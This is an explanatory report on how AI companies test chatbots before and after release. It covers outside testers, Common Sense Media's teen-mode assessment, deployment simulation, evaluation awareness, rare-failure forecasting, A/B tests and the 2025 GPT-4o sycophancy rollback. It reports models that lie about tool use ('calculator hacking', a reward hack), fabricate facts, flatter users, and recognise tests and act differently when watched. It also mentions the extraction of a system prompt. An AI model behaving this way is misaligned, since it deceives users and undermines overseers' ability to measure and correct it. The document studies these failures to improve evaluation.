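Outside testers have their clearest advantage in finding uses that the company did not foresee. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully recognised until afterwards how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before. Testers might have revealed this sooner if they could use the chatbot freely, but not if they were confined to a demo about dogs. Testers recruited a year earlier might also have missed it, because the habit was still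 growing.

Testers also bring local knowledge. A resident will notice when a chatbot sends someone to a clinic that closed last year. The company could put such facts in a test set, but it would need to know which towns to ask about and keep the answers up to date. Local knowledge also helps testers judge whether a reply suits the person who gets it. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney, who runs AI assessments at the nonprofit Common Sense Media, pointed out that teenagers in the United States talk about distress differently from teenagers in the Netherlands or Singapore. A rater in one country could therefore miss signs of distress in a message from another.

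Internal evaluation is better than trusted testing at catching plausible false facts, because people mostly ask a chatbot about things they don't know and so are less likely to notice these errors. Suppose a chatbot invents a believable detail once in 1,000 conversations, and testers recognise and report one in 500 of these details. Over 200,000 conversations, the programme has a 33% chance of receiving at least one report. If the chatbot insults its user once in 100,000 conversations and every insulted tester reports it, the chance is 86%. The company is therefore much more likely to hear about the insults, even though the invented details are 100 times as common.

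A count of complaints from trusted testers can't show that a chatbot meets a bar for groundedness. But if the company draws a random sample of the testers' conversations and has raters check every claim against sources, it gets checked answers to questions that real people asked.

Neither method is very good at finding harms that build up over weeks. The formula counts conversations, but a user who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot may never have one that looks bad by itself. Adding testers doesn't help if the harm takes three months to develop and the programme lasts six weeks. New accounts also lack the memory of earlier chats that a regular user's account builds up, and OpenAI found that in some cases this memory made sycophancy worse. A company could follow a smaller group for longer, interview them and compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot. That would be slow,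 and few launch schedules are likely to allow time for it.

Testing against determined attackers is a job for red teams, because trusted testers are known to the company and risk losing their invitation if they act like attackers. Attackers also search for failures deliberately rather than coming across them at random. They keep changing a prompt until it works and then tell others, so a failure that occurred once in a million conversations one day can occur thousands of times the next.

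### Raji's objection to controlled access

When Google announced AI Test Kitchen, Deborah Raji, a researcher who specialises in auditing AI systems, objected to Google's control over which prompts people could use and how they could interact with the model. She told The Verge that outsiders could therefore get only "a skewed understanding of how the system works", according to Quartz.

This objection is stronger than one about the small number of testers, because adding testers would not fix it. A million conversations about dogs would give a precise estimate only of how LaMDA behaves when discussing dogs. An academic who used the app and found nothing alarming could not honestly tell a journalist that LaMDA was safe, but Google could still say that academics had tried it.

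Google had reasons to keep control. Its red team had recently found subtle harmful outputs, and the company said its filters had reduced the risk without eliminating it. A narrow demo limits what can go wrong while engineers learn whether the filters work. Microsoft had released Tay to everyone on Twitter at once, so strangers saw its offensive posts.

Still, Google could have limited the number of people without limiting what they could ask. Letting a few dozen outside auditors chat freely with the system and publish after a delay would have exposed few people to harm and answered most of Raji's objection. Narrow demos seem reasonable for a company that wants to improve a product, but they give outsiders a poor basis for judging its safety.

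The debate has since shifted to what researchers may inspect. In July 2026 OpenAI offered free ChatGPT access to 100,000 academics, mainly in mathematics and the sciences. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), the offer did not meet a central request from people who study AI itself for access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse. Researchers reply that limited access makes it harder to evaluate models independently and reproduce results.

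The companies reasonably worry about publishing weights, because published weights can't be recalled. That worry is a much weaker reason to deny auditors pre-launch access through an ordinary chat window, which the company can cut off at any time.

### ChatGPT for Teens and testers nobody invited

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features turned on for users known or believed to be aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert about a dangerous conversation. Common Sense Media said at the launch, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, that it had not yet had a chance to test the new mode.

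Common Sense Media's researchers then tested the product through ordinary accounts. They had already run a full set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August, so they could repeat the same prompts after the launch and compare the replies. In October, after more than 4,000 prompts in all, they rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

The best-known finding is that new teen accounts triggered no alerts to parents, even when testers posed as teenagers in crisis and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The testers created more than a dozen of these accounts, linked each to a parent account and held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. In the broader testing, two accounts that had been in use for weeks produced four alerts in total. The researchers concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history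 of worrying conversations, not on how serious any one conversation is.

OpenAI disputed this, telling the researchers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. In a statement quoted in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it argued that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. It also said a technical problem may have delayed some messages, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

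The objection has some merit. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories, but they had presumably been linked for a long time too, so those four alerts fit either explanation. Common Sense Media replied that some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still got no alert, but it did not publish how many. With no alerts from 13 accounts, the true alert rate for such conversations could still be as high as about 21%, or 45% if only five accounts had been linked for long enough. Even 45% would be a poor result for explicit talk of suicide, but the evidence doesn't show why the alerts failed.

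Parents had not been told about the three-hour wait, because OpenAI added it to a help page only after seeing the draft assessment. A worried parent who linked the accounts one evening could have assumed that the alerts were already working. The outside testers ran into this problem because they did not know about the wait either. An invited tester would probably have been told about it and so would have avoided the problem.

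OpenAI's point about linking also does not affect the other findings. Before the tests, three psychiatrists had picked out 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. ChatGPT provided one for 77% of them before the launch and 74% after it. Common Sense Media had set a threshold of 95%. OpenAI does not seem to have published a numerical threshold for this feature.

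The shortfall is much better established than the decline. With 201 prompts, the 74% has a margin of error of about six points, so it is still far below 95%. A drop of three points between two rounds of that size could easily be due to chance. The share of replies that named a hotline fell further, from 33% to 23%, and for prompts about depression it fell from 63% to 3%. But the researchers acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so they can't attribute the drop to the teen mode. They also did not measure how closely their raters agreed, and they worked only from the San Francisco Bay Area.

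Some results were good. ChatGPT refused all the explicit sexual roleplay that testers tried, and it told teenagers to involve a trusted adult in 94% of crisis replies, up from 87%. The two alerts that arrived after the launch came within an hour, while one of the two before the launch had taken three days.

Other problems came from parts of the product that work well enough separately. While a tester was describing four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT asked them to compare two versions of a reply. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked the tester to rate the app. Parents could set "Study Hours", during which ChatGPT is supposed to tutor and not simply give answers, but a teenager could get out of them by deleting "@study" from a message. A few teenagers using ChatGPT for homework would probably have found this last problem within a day, but a test of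 the model alone would have missed all three.

In Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026), Tom Siegel, who heads the institute that did the testing, said the product "was launched hastily and hadn't been thoroughly tested". The results are consistent with that, but an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI missed a problem or found it and accepted it. At least one feature wasn't available for outsiders to test on launch day. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August but didn't switch them on until 10 September.

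Independent assessment also has limits. Engadget noted that the institute gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, although the harsh rating suggests the money did not buy favourable treatment. Common Sense Media also showed OpenAI a draft and corrected some facts, but kept control of the findings. The larger drawback is that the assessment came out about seven weeks after teenagers had started using the product.

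Common Sense Media wants access both before and after release. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, suggested in August that OpenAI try the alerts on a smaller group first and check both whether they were accurate and whether they left teenagers better off. The two proposals would work well together, because OpenAI could explain how the feature is meant to work and testers it did not choose could publish their findings before every teenager had it.

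### GPT-5.6 Sol and access as a safeguard

The word "trusted" has also come to describe customers given early access with government involvement. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, and two cheaper versions. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported that the Trump administration had approved only about 20 customers to use Sol at first. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, saying that the government had asked for the limited release and that OpenAI had told it which partners were taking part.

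Government officials feared that powerful models would help hackers find and exploit software flaws, and earlier that month an executive order had set up voluntary vetting before release. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross its own critical threshold for cyber risk, but that benchmarks could not capture every way of using the model. OpenAI kept the Sol preview small because users might harm others, whereas Google had kept AI Test Kitchen small mainly because LaMDA might say something harmful to its users.

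Anthropic had earlier taken its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline after a government directive, and then received permission to give Mythos to selected organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said he had reviewed research on Fable and found no risks that other public models didn't already pose. If he is right, keeping such a model from most customers prevents little harm, and the company loses those customers' feedback.

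OpenAI wanted to learn from the Sol preview. Sol's safeguards include programs that check for dangerous content as the model writes. In riskier cases they can pause a reply while a larger model reviews the conversation, which sometimes delays or blocks legitimate work. Trusted partners are good at finding these errors. If the safeguards wrongly block one request in 200, a customer that sends 2,000 requests should encounter about ten wrongful blocks, and a programmer whose work is interrupted is likely to complain.

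The same partners are unlikely to find attacks that the safeguards miss, because they were chosen as people unlikely to attempt any. Twenty such customers could use the model for a month without incident, and OpenAI would still know little about how well it resists criminals. To test that resistance, OpenAI relied on outside experts, who continued their red-teaming during the preview, and on more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks (a GPU hour is one hour of work by a specialised chip, measured here in Nvidia A100 equivalents).

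The preview also left out the chatbot's ordinary users. Partners got GPT-5.6 through the API and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, but not through ChatGPT. Their feedback could improve the model, but it could not show how well the new version would serve someone asking ChatGPT about a rash or a divorce. OpenAI planned to bring the model to ChatGPT within weeks.

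## Forecasting behaviour from recorded conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can take ordinary users' recorded conversations with the current model, give them to an unreleased model, and see how it replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers work at OpenAI, so they could check their forecasts against what ChatGPT did after each release.

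### How deployment simulation works

Engineers first pick user messages at random from recent conversations and delete everything that comes after each one in its conversation. Suppose a user asked for a letter to a landlord, got a draft, and then asked whether the landlord could keep the deposit. If the engineers pick the deposit question, the new model receives the original request, the old model's draft and that question, and writes its own answer.

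An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list. The team adds any important ones, writes grading instructions for every item and freezes them. A language model applies the instructions to the last reply in each conversation, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast for that kind of failure. After the release, the team runs the same grader on a sample of real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates. This comparison can show that a forecast of, say, 25 failures per 100,000 replies was wrong. Most pre-release tests lack this step, and a score on a fixed test set doesn't predict how often a model will fail in public use.

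Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The team tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech or encouragement of delusions, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

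OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) does not forecast groundedness, because ordinary factual errors are not among the behaviours it covers. According to the appendix, a reply falls into the "Fabricated Facts" category only if the model presents something as true after its own reasoning has indicated that it isn't. A wrong date that the reasoning treats as correct doesn't count. The paper describes its technique as a general one that could forecast any property of a released model. A company could add a grader that compares claims with sources, but the forecast would inherit that grader's errors, which can be large.

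### How accurate the forecasts were

For its headline result, OpenAI checked whether the simulation correctly predicted if failures would become more or less common from one model to the next, counting only failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It compared the simulation with the "Challenging Prompts" test it already reports in its system cards, which covers only disallowed content and uses real prompts that earlier models had answered badly. OpenAI warns that this test's error rates don't represent average traffic. In the 13 cases where a comparison was possible, the simulation predicted the right direction 12 times (92%) and the Challenging Prompts test 7 times (54%).

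The two methods gave conflicting results in some cases, including help with violent crime. On the hard prompts, 2.9% of GPT-5.4's replies were unsafe, slightly more than GPT-5.2's 2.1%. In public use, however, the rate fell from about 25 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to about 16 with GPT-5.4, which matched the simulation's forecast.

The gap between 92% and 54% comes from only five of the 13 cases, and three of those concern extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to the hard prompts on that subject, so the prompts couldn't predict a rise or a fall, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate barely changed, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. The simulation still looks more accurate, but 13 cases are too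 few to say by how much.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Half of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate, so a typical forecast for a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be between about 7 and 15. A few were much further off. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
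|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simplest possible forecast is that each failure will be as common in the new model as in the last one. Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat this no-change forecast, and it didn't. Their main score for each category was

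score = −[k × ln p + (1 − k) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast share of bad replies, k is the observed share, and a lower score is better. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, by a margin that chance could easily produce. The score gives most weight to common failures. Missing by a factor of 2.5 on fabricated facts therefore cost the simulation more than missing by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking.

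The researchers report that the simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 others. OpenAI's blog post gives only the first, more favourable result. This is partly justified, because a company tests a new model to find out what has changed, and a no-change forecast cannot identify those changes in advance.

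However, nobody knows before a release which categories belong in that subset. A manager would have seen only the forecasts. They implied a change of at least 1.5 times from GPT-5.2's observed rates in eight categories, and in three of those the actual rate moved in the opposite direction. Comparing simulated rates for both models, as the researchers did when they tested direction, is probably safer because any bias that affects both simulations largely cancels out.

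The published GPT-5.4 figures also come from predictions registered after the model's release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered the set it published on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. With the first set, the simulation's lead over the hard prompts was small enough to be chance. The team later corrected two mistakes in its baseline figures even though each correction made its own method look worse, which is a good reason to trust the reporting, though not yet the method.

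### Calculator hacking

The researchers use the term "calculator hacking" for a behaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that scores well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. This also matters for groundedness because a user who believes the chatbot has searched may assume that a web page supports the answer.

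This was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the four models. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found it before GPT-5.1's release, using conversations with the older GPT-5. This is encouraging because no one would have needed to anticipate the failure and write prompts for it.

But this is a single case, and the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit. One success in one attempt rules out only a detection rate below 5%, at 95% confidence. Calculator hacking was also fairly common in GPT-5.1, so it was easier to detect than a rare failure would be.

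The forecast for GPT-5.4 gives more cause for doubt. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. If this behaviour had first appeared in GPT-5.4, about 200,000 simulated replies would have contained only about three examples. The researchers assume that their audit reliably finds a new failure once it appears ten times in a sample, so the audit might have missed it.

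To find out why forecasts missed, the team had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from its own release and from GPT-5.2's. Any difference between the first set of rewritten replies and GPT-5.4's actual public behaviour comes from the simulated environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. If the two rewritten sets differ from each other, the cause is a change in what users were asking. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that handled the model differently from the live product. They say they have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helps.

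### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Another advantage of recorded conversations over test prompts is that they don't look like a test. A model's ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first reports of it to Claude 3 Opus. While answering a question about some documents, the model remarked that an odd sentence might be there "to test if I was paying attention".

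Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the traditional test runs as evaluations, depending on the test, compared with 5.4% of the real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. The signs of a test were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or looking for help with schoolwork.

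A model may recognise a test when asked but not otherwise think about whether it is being tested, so the team also searched the models' reasoning for signs that they did. In alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives people or evades control, GPT-5.2 stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might oversee or grade it in 62% to 76% of test runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

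Offline results are harder to interpret when a model can recognise tests, and adding more prompts doesn't fix this. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary conversations but in only 0.2% of those it takes for tests. A test set that it nearly always recognises will show a rate of about 0.2%, and a larger set will only give a more precise estimate of that lower rate. Tests can also overstate the rate, because, as Li and colleagues note, a model may misbehave when it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences.

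OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations of current models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because its output referred to being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

When a prompt looks like a test, scores for factual recall are likely to be distorted less than scores for honesty or safety. The resemblance can lead a model to refuse a dangerous request, but it can't help the model recall someone's birthday. A model might still guess more readily when a question looks like part of an exam.

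Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, independently tested how well models recognise tests. They asked 12 models to sort 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones, and measured the chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model outscored its older ones. The scores are far from perfect, which suggests that OpenAI's figure of almost 100% partly reflects how obvious its particular tests were.

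They also found a problem with replaying conversations. Every judge model they tried, whichever company had made it, rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use. Differences of this kind accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores, when they should have accounted for none. Regenerating the last reply, or even the last nine messages, didn't remove the effect. OpenAI's figure of 5.1% comes from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations, so it doesn't apply to a model continuing another model's conversations.

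Using conversations recorded with another model may have little effect on the forecast if the two are successive models from the same company. In the GPT-5.4 study, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, the simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would mention being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 2.2. A company that replays conversations from a competitor's chatbot should be more cautious.

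*AIs will be used in unhinged configurations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a model's behaviour in a strange test can still matter because real use includes plenty of bizarre instructions and buggy software.

### What replayed conversations miss

The simulation produces only one new reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to that reply or whether a harmful pattern would build up over the next twenty turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but their estimates didn't meaningfully improve. The forecast for emotional reliance, in which a chatbot encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself, was too low by a factor of three. The single-reply limit may not be the cause, since the no-change forecast missed by almost as much and the researchers trace most of their large errors to the simulated environment.

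The sample also excludes a lot of traffic: business accounts, the API, Codex, conversations with attached files, users who have opted out of having their data used to improve models, and Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations that people don't want to keep. Some of these probably contain the most sensitive questions. A forecast that is accurate for the sample may be wrong for the excluded traffic.

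Old conversations can't contain requests for a feature that doesn't exist yet. The researchers warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a large change in what a model can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a change in a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the company saw new failures that its existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and it paused access while it built new evaluations. Usage shifts even without new features. The typical failure rate varied more over the life of a single model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the system prompt during those periods.

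Tools also make forecasting difficult, because a coding assistant may edit files or contact other systems, and letting an unreleased model do so could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second language model simulate the tools' responses. The company tried this on about 120,000 of its own employees' Codex sessions, giving the second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. With these resources, the simulated session passed for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%; random guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has since reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

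Grading errors are harder to notice because the same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate, so a consistent mistake will appear in both. If the grader misses half of all hate speech, the forecast can match the observed rate perfectly while both are half the true rate. For deception, the grader also relies on reading the model's reasoning, which Williams and colleagues expect to stop working if future models reason less openly.

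A sample of this size cannot show very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, and says that red-teaming and targeted tests are still needed for anything rarer.

A forecast can stop a launch only if the developer has also decided what forecast rate is too high. In the Codex experiment, the simulation showed that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI says the method has informed its release decisions, but neither its blog post nor the paper gives a forecast rate that would block a release.

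### Public conversations as a substitute

No outside group seems to have replicated the ChatGPT forecasts, and none could do so exactly without OpenAI's private data. The researchers therefore tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to have their conversations published.

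Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations. Their forecasts missed the observed rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The team also used the forecasts to predict which of two models would show more of a given failure, and was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

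Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models in the same way. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in public, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. However, the range containing 95% of the forecasts ran from about 11 times too low to about 11 times too high. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could therefore mean anywhere from about one case to more than 100.

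The forecasts were worst for failures that involve tools or long tasks, which are scarce in WildChat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll say that the errors for tool and long-task failures were about 37 times as large as for the others. They also give an average error of 3.6 times for the wider group of misalignment categories. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so they presumably measure different things.

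Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment forecasts only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse. This matters for studying hallucination because a confident tone is most misleading when the model's reasoning expressed uncertainty.

The main benefit for outsiders is being able to test models from competing companies on the same realistic conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 conversations and GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For those models, Sheahan and Carroll's ranking agreed with Petri's on 53 of 55 pairs. They suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something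 about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that both rankings may mostly reflect everyday faults such as hallucination and poor handling of instructions.

They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out bias. An auditor could easily repeat the ranking with judges from other companies. The results would still describe models accessed through an API, which can behave differently in the chat window.

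### Extrapolating to failures too rare to observe

A company worried about a failure too rare to appear in any of these samples can try to estimate how close its model comes to it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a prompt that draws a refusal today may draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, which testers can measure even when every reply they have seen was harmless.

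Most of the danger usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger number of users will send worse prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Then −ln Q is 13.8 for the first and 9.2 for the second, so making n ten times larger multiplies it by two thirds. Two more steps give 4.1 at n = 100,000, which is a probability of about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would almost certainly have found nothing, yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will work about once in 60 attempts.

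The researchers tried this on Claude models with automatically written requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A simpler statistical method underestimated the risk of the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method. Underestimates are the more important error to avoid because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

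A forecast that is within a factor of ten can distinguish a remote danger from a likely one, but it isn't accurate enough to enforce a precise launch bar. Most of the experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, because a computer can calculate that quickly. A more realistic experiment, which checked for any useful instructions, needed at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. The largest populations the team checked were about a thousand times the size of the test, which is still far below a popular chatbot's daily traffic.

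Later work tries to reduce the number of samples needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a model towards harmful replies to make them common, then correcting for the steering. If steering makes a reply 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using more accurate estimates of this kind in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

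Even when the estimates take fewer resources to produce, the extrapolation still assumes that the test prompts resemble those the public will send. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ. Recent conversations may be close enough for everyday use, but attackers adapt to each new model, so releasing it can make the sample out of date.

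## Small live trials, gradual opening and rollback

Replaying recorded conversations can show how a new model would answer, but not how people would react to its answers. To learn that, a company has to let some people use the model. Most companies start with a small share of users, widen access in steps, and keep the old version ready in case they need to restore it.

### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, software randomly gives each user either the current chatbot or the new version. It usually bases the choice on the account number, so the same person gets the same version every day. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, habits and everything else. If the groups then behave more differently than chance would explain, the new version is the likely cause.

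OpenAI compares the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two replies shown side by side, and their patterns of use. Ratings come only from people who choose to give them. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up, since people who click thumbs-down are at least motivated by frustration. Usage data cover everyone in the trial but are harder to interpret. Someone may send more messages because the chatbot is useful, or because its first answer was bad.

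A version wins if it does better on the measures the company cares about. A careful team chooses these before the trial and adds others that must not get worse, such as the crash rate. If nobody checks the answers against sources, a win is no evidence that the new version is better grounded.

### Why users may prefer a worse chatbot

Suppose 10% of the current version's answers are wrong. The candidate gets 13% wrong but has a warmer tone. Users notice only one wrong answer in five, and they approve of 10% of the ones they notice. They approve of 70% of the current version's other answers, and 73% of the candidate's because of its tone. The overall approval rates are then

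current version: 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 10% = 68.8%

candidate: 0.974 × 73% + 0.026 × 10% = 71.4%

With 20,000 ratings in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.9 points, so the candidate wins easily even though it makes 30% more mistakes. More ratings would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

Honesty has the same problem. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. In an A/B test, the same person always does both. Someone who asks whether their business plan is good has a stake in the answer that an outside rater doesn't.

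Usage can be even more misleading. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may result from loneliness rather than cause it, but either way a company can't assume that more use means happier users.

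An average also hides harm to a small group. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial group of 50,000 people would include about 35 such users. If the new version made all 35 worse, the average rating would hardly change, and usage might even rise, because some people in this state chat for hours.

To reduce these problems, a company can have raters check a random sample of replies from both groups for errors and flattery.

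### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each one, it tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

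One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards that steer training. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

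honest reply: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply: 0.6 + 0.3w

Once w is above one third, training favours flattery, although the main signal still prefers honesty. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because its metrics included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn users' approval will do well on those.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI chose the update. They and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former employees of the company. Engineers narrowed many candidates to the few with the best intelligence and safety scores and tested those on users. Users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised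 users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some expert testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning about a known problem, which is worse than ignoring vague unease. Nobody disputes that the launch process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched HH because users in the trial liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

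The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and decided on Sunday to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying subscribers did.

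The system prompt may have made the flattery worse. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the version in use before the rollback and said it included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI's account doesn't include the wording, so this remains an outsider's claim.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

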